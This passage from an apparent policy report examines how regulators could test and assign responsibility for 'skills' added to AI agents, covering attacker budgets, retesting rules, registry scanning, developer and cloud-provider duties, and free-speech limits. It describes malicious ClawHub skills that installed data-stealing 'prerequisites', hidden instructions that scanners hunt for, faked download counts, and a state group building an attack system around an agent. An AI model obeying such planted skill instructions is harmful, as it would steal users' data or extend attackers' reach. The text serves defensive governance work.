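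For example, a regulator might consider one person with $1,000 and a week, using public skills. At the earlier prices, $1,000 buys about 180 million tokens, more than three times the 50 million in AISI's larger budget. A criminal group with $100,000 and three months could develop its own skills. It could buy 18 billion tokens, about 14 times as many as Tan and colleagues used to revise skills on three benchmarks.

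These examples also show why a law should state the budget in money as well as tokens. If the price of a token halves, an attacker with the same money can buy twice as many, and a test with a fixed token limit becomes too weak. The time allowed also matters, because new skills will appear during those three months.

This approach limits what a test has to cover and gives the developer and the regulator the same conditions to work from. Its weakness is that it depends on an accurate description of the attacker. A regulator may misjudge the attacker's money or expertise, and a hostile government may have secret data that no tester can obtain. Goemans and colleagues accept that a developer may still be unable to anticipate everything that other people will get its model to do.

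### When to test again and who pays

A skill published after a system's release can make an earlier test result obsolete. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU's code already requires the full risk process before a significant update as well as before release. That would cover a major change by the developer, but not a skill that somebody else publishes.

Goemans and colleagues suggest watching agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites, research papers and social media for new techniques, and reassessing models already in use when one appears. Thousands of new skills appear on some days, so a regulator needs a rule for ignoring most of them. It could order a new test when the system's last score, plus the largest relevant gain published since, reaches the legal limit. If the limit were 50%, a system that last scored 45% would need a new test after a published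 gain of 5 points, while one that scored 20% would need a gain of 30. Researchers tend to publish results that favour their own methods, so this rule would lead to some unnecessary tests. It would also miss skills that people keep private, which is a reason to add a regular test, perhaps every six months while a model is widely used.

The computation for these tests is affordable. A paired test on 87 tasks, with three attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt, would cost at most about $144,000 at GPT-5.5 prices. With 780 tasks and one attempt at each, it would cost about $429,000. Running the 780-task test three times in a year would cost about $1.3 million, or 9% of the estimated $14 million for a training run at 10^25 FLOP. Only systems that score near the line would need the 780-task test.

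Writing the tasks may cost more than running them, since SkillsBench drew on 142 contributors to produce its 87 tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that outside testers often lack money, and that it is still unclear whether a cheaper test with less compute counts as good practice. AISI is developing ways to forecast high-budget results from lower-budget runs.

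Developers of commercial models could pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose the tester. The tester would have less reason to please the developer than under a direct contract. A company that sells its own harness and skill library could pay for tests of that product in the same way. Public money would probably have to cover the search for dangerous public skills and many tests of open-weight models, because there may be no company to charge when people combine these skills and models.

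## Who could be made responsible for added skills

Before an agent opens a skill, an author writes it, a public registry may list it, a company may copy it into a private library, and a harness loads it for a user. A law could give duties to the people or companies behind any of these steps, or to the companies that supply the model and the computers it runs on. The choice depends partly on who can see a skill, test it and stop people from using it.

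### From author to user

| Where the skill is | Who can see it | Who can test it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| With its author | The author | The author | The author, until someone copies it |
| Public registry | Anyone | The registry, developers, researchers and regulators | The registry can remove the listing but not the copies |
| Company's private library | The company | The company and any testers it admits | The company |
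| Harness using a hosted model | The user, and the model's host for text that reaches the model | The user, the harness company and the host | The harness company or the host |
| Harness using an open-weight model on private hardware | The user | The user | The user |

A skill's author knows what it is for but usually not which models will use it. The skill's header can list tools the agent may use without asking, but the list is a poor guide to what the skill can do. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces. Of the 6,061 with a readable header, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill's files could do. The list also doesn't restrict the skill. In at least one major agent, it only removes the permission prompts the user would otherwise see.

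Private libraries are harder for outsiders to examine. Anthropic reports that the internal data science agent at Vercel, a web-hosting company, uses about 100 skills. A regulator who searched the public registries might find none of them. The company that hosts the model can see more, because the harness sends it the text of each skill the agent opens. But a skill's scripts can stay on the user's machine, in which case the host receives only their output.

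A harness can limit what a skill does. Jiang and colleagues propose four levels of trust. At the first, the agent sees only the skill's name and description. At the second it can read the instructions, at the third it can act under supervision or in a sealed environment, and at the fourth it can act without asking. One safety violation would move a skill down a level. Goemans and colleagues suggest similar limits on what agents can access, along with unique identifiers that would help investigators trace an agent's actions, and call this "agent governance". These limits protect users from bad skills, but someone who wants to cause harm can choose an open-source harness and remove them.

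### What public registries check

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that became popular in early 2026. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, counted 33,399 skills there in March, 65,175 in June and 68,096 in July. Other directories were already larger in March, when *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) collected 148,155 skills from SkillsMP and 76,115 from Skills.rest, some of them duplicates.

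At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish skills on ClawHub. An audit of 2,857 skills found 341 malicious ones, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026). Almost all of these included instructions to install a fake "prerequisite" that stole data from Apple computers. ClawHub then began scanning every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service owned by Google. It blocked skills judged malicious, put warnings on suspicious ones and repeated the scans daily, according to The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026).

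In June, ClawHub added SkillSpector, a scanner from the chip company NVIDIA, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenClaw adds NVIDIA SkillSpector to ClawHub checks* (2026). SkillSpector looks for risks specific to agents, such as hidden instructions. OpenClaw says that before ClawHub publishes a skill, an AI agent now compares the results of SkillSpector, VirusTotal and a search for dangerous code patterns, then labels the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's warnings don't block a skill by themselves.

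The scanners rarely all flag the same skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three scanners for 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of the skills and VirusTotal 8%, but all three scanners flagged only 0.69%. Xiong and Zhang had two people review 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The best scanner caught about 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought needed attention, and the worst caught 22%. The reviewers also had concerns about roughly a quarter of the skills that no scanner had flagged. These rates come from a pool of 276 skills and may not hold for the whole registry.

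Vercel's public directory, skills.sh, has a looser rule. It displays security audits by partner companies and excludes a skill only if the skill fails all of them, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*. Each registry's rules also cover only its own listings. *Scan Before You Install* (2026) proposes a common marketplace, run by a neutral party, that would apply the same checks to skills from many sources. The paper also proposes analyzing the skills a user has installed together, since two skills that are harmless alone can be unsafe in combination.

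These checks mainly protect the person who installs a skill. None of ClawHub's scanners runs an agent with and without the skill to see whether the skill makes the agent better at something dangerous. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) finds that marketplaces mostly rate software-engineering skills for safety, quality and readiness, and that ClawHub's ratings don't directly test whether a skill works in new settings. A well-written skill with no malware could therefore pass even if it gave a weak model a serious hacking ability.

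Some registries host hacking tools openly. In Pandey and colleagues' sample, 345 skills showed some sign of a threat, and roughly a third of those were tools for attacking computer systems. Security professionals use such tools to test their own defences. Pandey and colleagues call it a policy question whether a marketplace should host them.

### Managing a skill after publication

Several proposals would manage skills for as long as people use them. In *SkillsVote*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that controls which skills reach an agent and which lessons enter the library afterwards. They profiled more than a million open-source skills, recording what software each one needs, how good it is and whether a program could check its results.

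In SkillsVote, one agent searches the library when a task arrives, reads promising skills in full and passes a few to the agent that will do the work. SkillsVote afterwards divides the record of the attempt into subtasks and attributes each result to a skill, the agent's own exploration, the environment or a misleading measure of success. It updates the library only when a subtask succeeded and the agent discovered something reusable.

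On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a library built from earlier tasks raised GPT-5.2's score from 51.1% to 58.9% and GPT-5.5's from 79.8% to 81.2%. A fixed selection of 10,000 public skills also helped GPT-5.2 but lowered GPT-5.5's score to 78.1%. The records might be more useful to a regulator than these gains, because an investigator could use them to identify which skill contributed to an incident. But SkillsVote selects skills that help agents succeed, so without a separate test for danger, it would keep a skill that made an agent better at breaking into networks.

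Jiang and colleagues recommend that authors sign their skills cryptographically and that users stay on a fixed version until they have checked the next one. A signature shows who published a file and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether it is safe. ClawHub has proposed signing, but had not introduced it when Koc and colleagues described its checks. Of the 2,871 skills in Pandey and colleagues' sample that declared outside software they rely on, 99% had at least one component without a fixed version, so these skills can change without any action by their authors.

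Li's survey of changing skill libraries covers records of each skill's origin and a way to return to an earlier version. A company ordered to withdraw a dangerous skill would need both, because it would have to find every copy in its products and replace it with something that still works.

### The base model's developer

A law could require the developer to look for skills that make its released models more dangerous, retest the models and restrict misuse. For a hosted model, this duty would cover private skills as well as public ones. Goemans and colleagues give the example of a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex attack system around Claude Code in autumn 2025. Anthropic could act against the group because it hosted the model the group depended on, and it later reported disrupting the campaign.

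Most large developers already watch for abuse, so the added cost would mainly be staff and repeated tests. Developers could share information about threats with one another and work with security agencies that have restricted data. Goemans and colleagues also recommend forecasting how much capability later additions could unlock. They expect this to work better for extra compute used to run the model, where researchers have found regular trends, than for tools and software around the model.

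*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that duties on the original developer will probably be necessary because so many companies modify models. Such duties would be weaker for open-weight models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that developers of open-weight models may lack information on a model's effects after release, and suggests that other ways of monitoring the market may be needed. These developers could still test their models with popular public skills, but they could not withdraw a model once it was released.

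### The company that builds the system

A company can also sell an agent that is much more capable than the model inside it. Goemans and colleagues argue that this company should take some responsibility for the added risk, because it knows the product best. It could test the finished system for dangerous abilities, limit access and report serious incidents. Unlike the EU's one-third rule, which depends on the compute used, this duty would depend on the gain in capability.

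This duty would cover private skills in commercial products, including products built on open-weight models or models below a compute threshold. It's the closest match to the problem of a company adding skills to someone else's model. Product liability and consumer protection laws already make such companies responsible for some kinds of harm, but those laws mostly apply after the harm has happened.

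The main difficulty is the number of companies. Suppose 10,000 companies each had to run 87 tasks with and without their skills, three times each. At a million tokens per attempt and the GPT-5.5 prices used earlier, each company would pay about $2,900, for a total of $29 million. At 50 million tokens per attempt, the total could reach $1.4 billion, most of it spent testing harmless products such as language tutors and customer-service agents.

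A regulator could limit the duty to systems built for sensitive work. Goemans and colleagues mention coding, machine-learning research and cybersecurity. Coding alone covers many systems, so the law might need a further test, such as whether the system scores well above its base model on a short set of dangerous tasks. Some companies would then have to run that test to find out whether the law covered them. The base model's developer could reduce their work by publishing its own tests in detail.

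### The organisation as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply the law to large AI developers instead of individual models. Whether the law covers a company could depend on its annual spending on AI research and development or on compute. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly.

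One of their reasons is that a compute threshold can miss small models that turn out to be unusually strong. Their example is OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many leading models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly used too little compute to fall under California's vetoed SB 1047. The company's duties under an entity rule would apply whether it improved its products with a new model, better algorithms or a skill library.

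The regulator could require the company to have a procedure for assessing new skills before it used or sold them. The procedure would also cover skills that the company used only internally, for instance to speed up its own AI research. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies develop frontier systems, at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars each, so the rule would affect few companies, and they could afford it.

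Their proposal would miss a small company that built a dangerous skill library on an open model. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing could favour established firms, and that internal rules can become box-ticking. For example, a company's skill review committee could write a report for every meeting without ever running a serious test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warns that thresholds based on a company's overall size could cover large firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. A trigger based on AI spending would avoid most of that problem.

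Outside audits could make superficial compliance harder. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes audits of leading AI companies and defines frontier AI as models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general benchmarks. Because the definition includes systems, an auditor could count the improvement from skills. But a skill that helped with only one dangerous task might not qualify a company's system as frontier AI, since the benchmarks measure general ability.

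The US government is considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, according to Lawfare. Its rules would bind all frontier developers, with appeals to a government supervisor and then to the federal courts. Such a body might update rules on skills faster than a legislature, but critics fear that the industry would control it or that its rules would stifle development.

### Registries

A registry could be required to verify its publishers, keep old versions, remove skills that authorities have shown to be dangerous, and tell regulators when a worrying skill becomes popular. Verifying publishers would catch some mass abuse. Jiang and colleagues report that 12 accounts uploaded the 1,184 malicious skills that researchers eventually found on ClawHub, and that one account uploaded 677 of them.

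Keeping old versions of skills would help investigators. The public archive of ClawHub's skill files became inaccessible while Xiong and Zhang were studying it, and the registry stopped providing the text of users' comments. Anyone who later needed to check what a skill had contained would have had to find a private copy.

A registry could also test skills for dangerous abilities. Going by Xiong and Zhang's figures, ClawHub gained about 205 new listings a day between 22 June and 14 July. Trying each one once on ten dangerous tasks, with a million tokens per attempt, would cost about $11,000 a day, or $4 million a year. A volunteer-run registry couldn't afford that, and one attempt per task would still miss many dangerous abilities. The registry could test only skills whose text suggests a relevant use, or only popular ones. The most-downloaded 1% of ClawHub's skills (about 650) account for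 21% of downloads. But publishers can fake popularity. Jiang and colleagues describe a skill that reached the top of ClawHub's ranking with the help of 4,000 false downloads.

Removing a skill's listing doesn't remove copies, and its author can still email the file or post it on another site. Strict scanning would also block a lot of harmless work. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran the scanner SkillSpector, with its optional AI analysis turned off, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files at their small firm. None of the files was malicious, but the scanner produced 276 serious warnings, of which 97.5% were false alarms, including some about security instructions that quoted an attack to guard against it. But it did block nine of ten bad skills they had planted.

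### Cloud providers

Many people who run open-weight models rent chips from a cloud company. Goemans and colleagues describe how the company could look for misuse by verifying customers' identities, scanning the content of some customers' work, or watching for unusual patterns of computation. These checks could catch someone using a private skill with an open-weight model, which the model's developer can't see happening.

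Each method has problems. Identity checks can conflict with privacy rules, and a verified customer can still do harm. Reading customers' work is worse for privacy and may be impossible if a customer encrypts it. Patterns of computation reveal less about the customer, but a dangerous task may not use enough compute to stand out. A good skill can make such a task even harder to detect by reducing the agent's work. In one experiment described earlier, a revised skill cut an agent's token use by more than half.

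Goemans and colleagues think the methods would work best together. For example, a provider might inspect a few records only if an automated filter had found signs of work on a pathogen, computing use had risen sharply, and the verified customer had no legitimate reason for either. Nobody has studied in depth whether this would be lawful and affordable. It would also miss anyone who runs a model on their own computers.

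### Harmless text and free speech

Most skills contain ordinary instructions. Only about 10% of those in Koc and colleagues' collection included code files. About half of Pandey and colleagues' sample, mainly style guides, reference material and written advice, scored zero for exposure to security risks. Xiong and Zhang found that 85% of ClawHub's skills showed signs that the agent might use a privileged ability, such as running commands or connecting to the internet. But their detector counts a web address as a sign, so many of these skills are probably harmless too.

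A duty on every author would therefore apply to a hydrologist who publishes 600 words on how to count flood days. Anthropic notes that people who aren't developers wrote some of the most popular skills on skills.sh. Few of them could afford to test a skill with many models, and they could not know which other skills people might combine with it. Many would probably stop publishing, while someone with bad intentions could still share a skill file privately.

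In the United States, such a duty could also violate the First Amendment. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. That distinction is hard to apply to a skill, because the same English sentences can teach a person and direct an agent. A ban on the skill might therefore also ban a textbook chapter.

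The objection is much weaker against duties on companies that sell or run systems. Requiring a company to test its hacking agent before selling it doesn't stop anyone from publishing advice on hacking. Requiring registries to keep records and check identities restricts speech less than requiring them to remove skills, although identity checks would end anonymous publication. Removal orders would be easier to defend if they applied only to specific skills shown to be dangerous and if authors could appeal. An author who wrote a skill to steal passwords would still be liable under existing laws against fraud and malware.

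### Measures that need no responsible party

None of these duties would reliably stop a person who writes a skill and uses it with an open-weight model at home. Goemans and colleagues therefore recommend "societal resilience", meaning measures that make society harder to damage, whichever system an attacker uses.

Some of these measures apply to physical steps that an AI can't do alone. To make a dangerous virus, for example, an attacker may need to order DNA from a company. The company can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the attacker learned the method from a frontier model, a skill or a library book. The US government's AI Action Plan calls for federally funded researchers to use suppliers with strong screening. An attacker without federal funding could choose another supplier, so the protection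 would be stronger if every supplier had to screen orders. Screening can also miss a sequence that doesn't resemble a known threat.

Faster software repair does the same for cyberattacks. A skill that exploits a particular flaw stops working on each computer that receives the fix. Defenders have to find the flaw, write and test a fix, and get people to install it, and a delay at any step gives attackers more time. Agents with good skills can help with the first two steps. Installation is often slow in places such as hospitals and factories, where an update can interrupt essential equipment, so public money for spare equipment and technical staff could prevent attacks that no rule about models or skills would stop.
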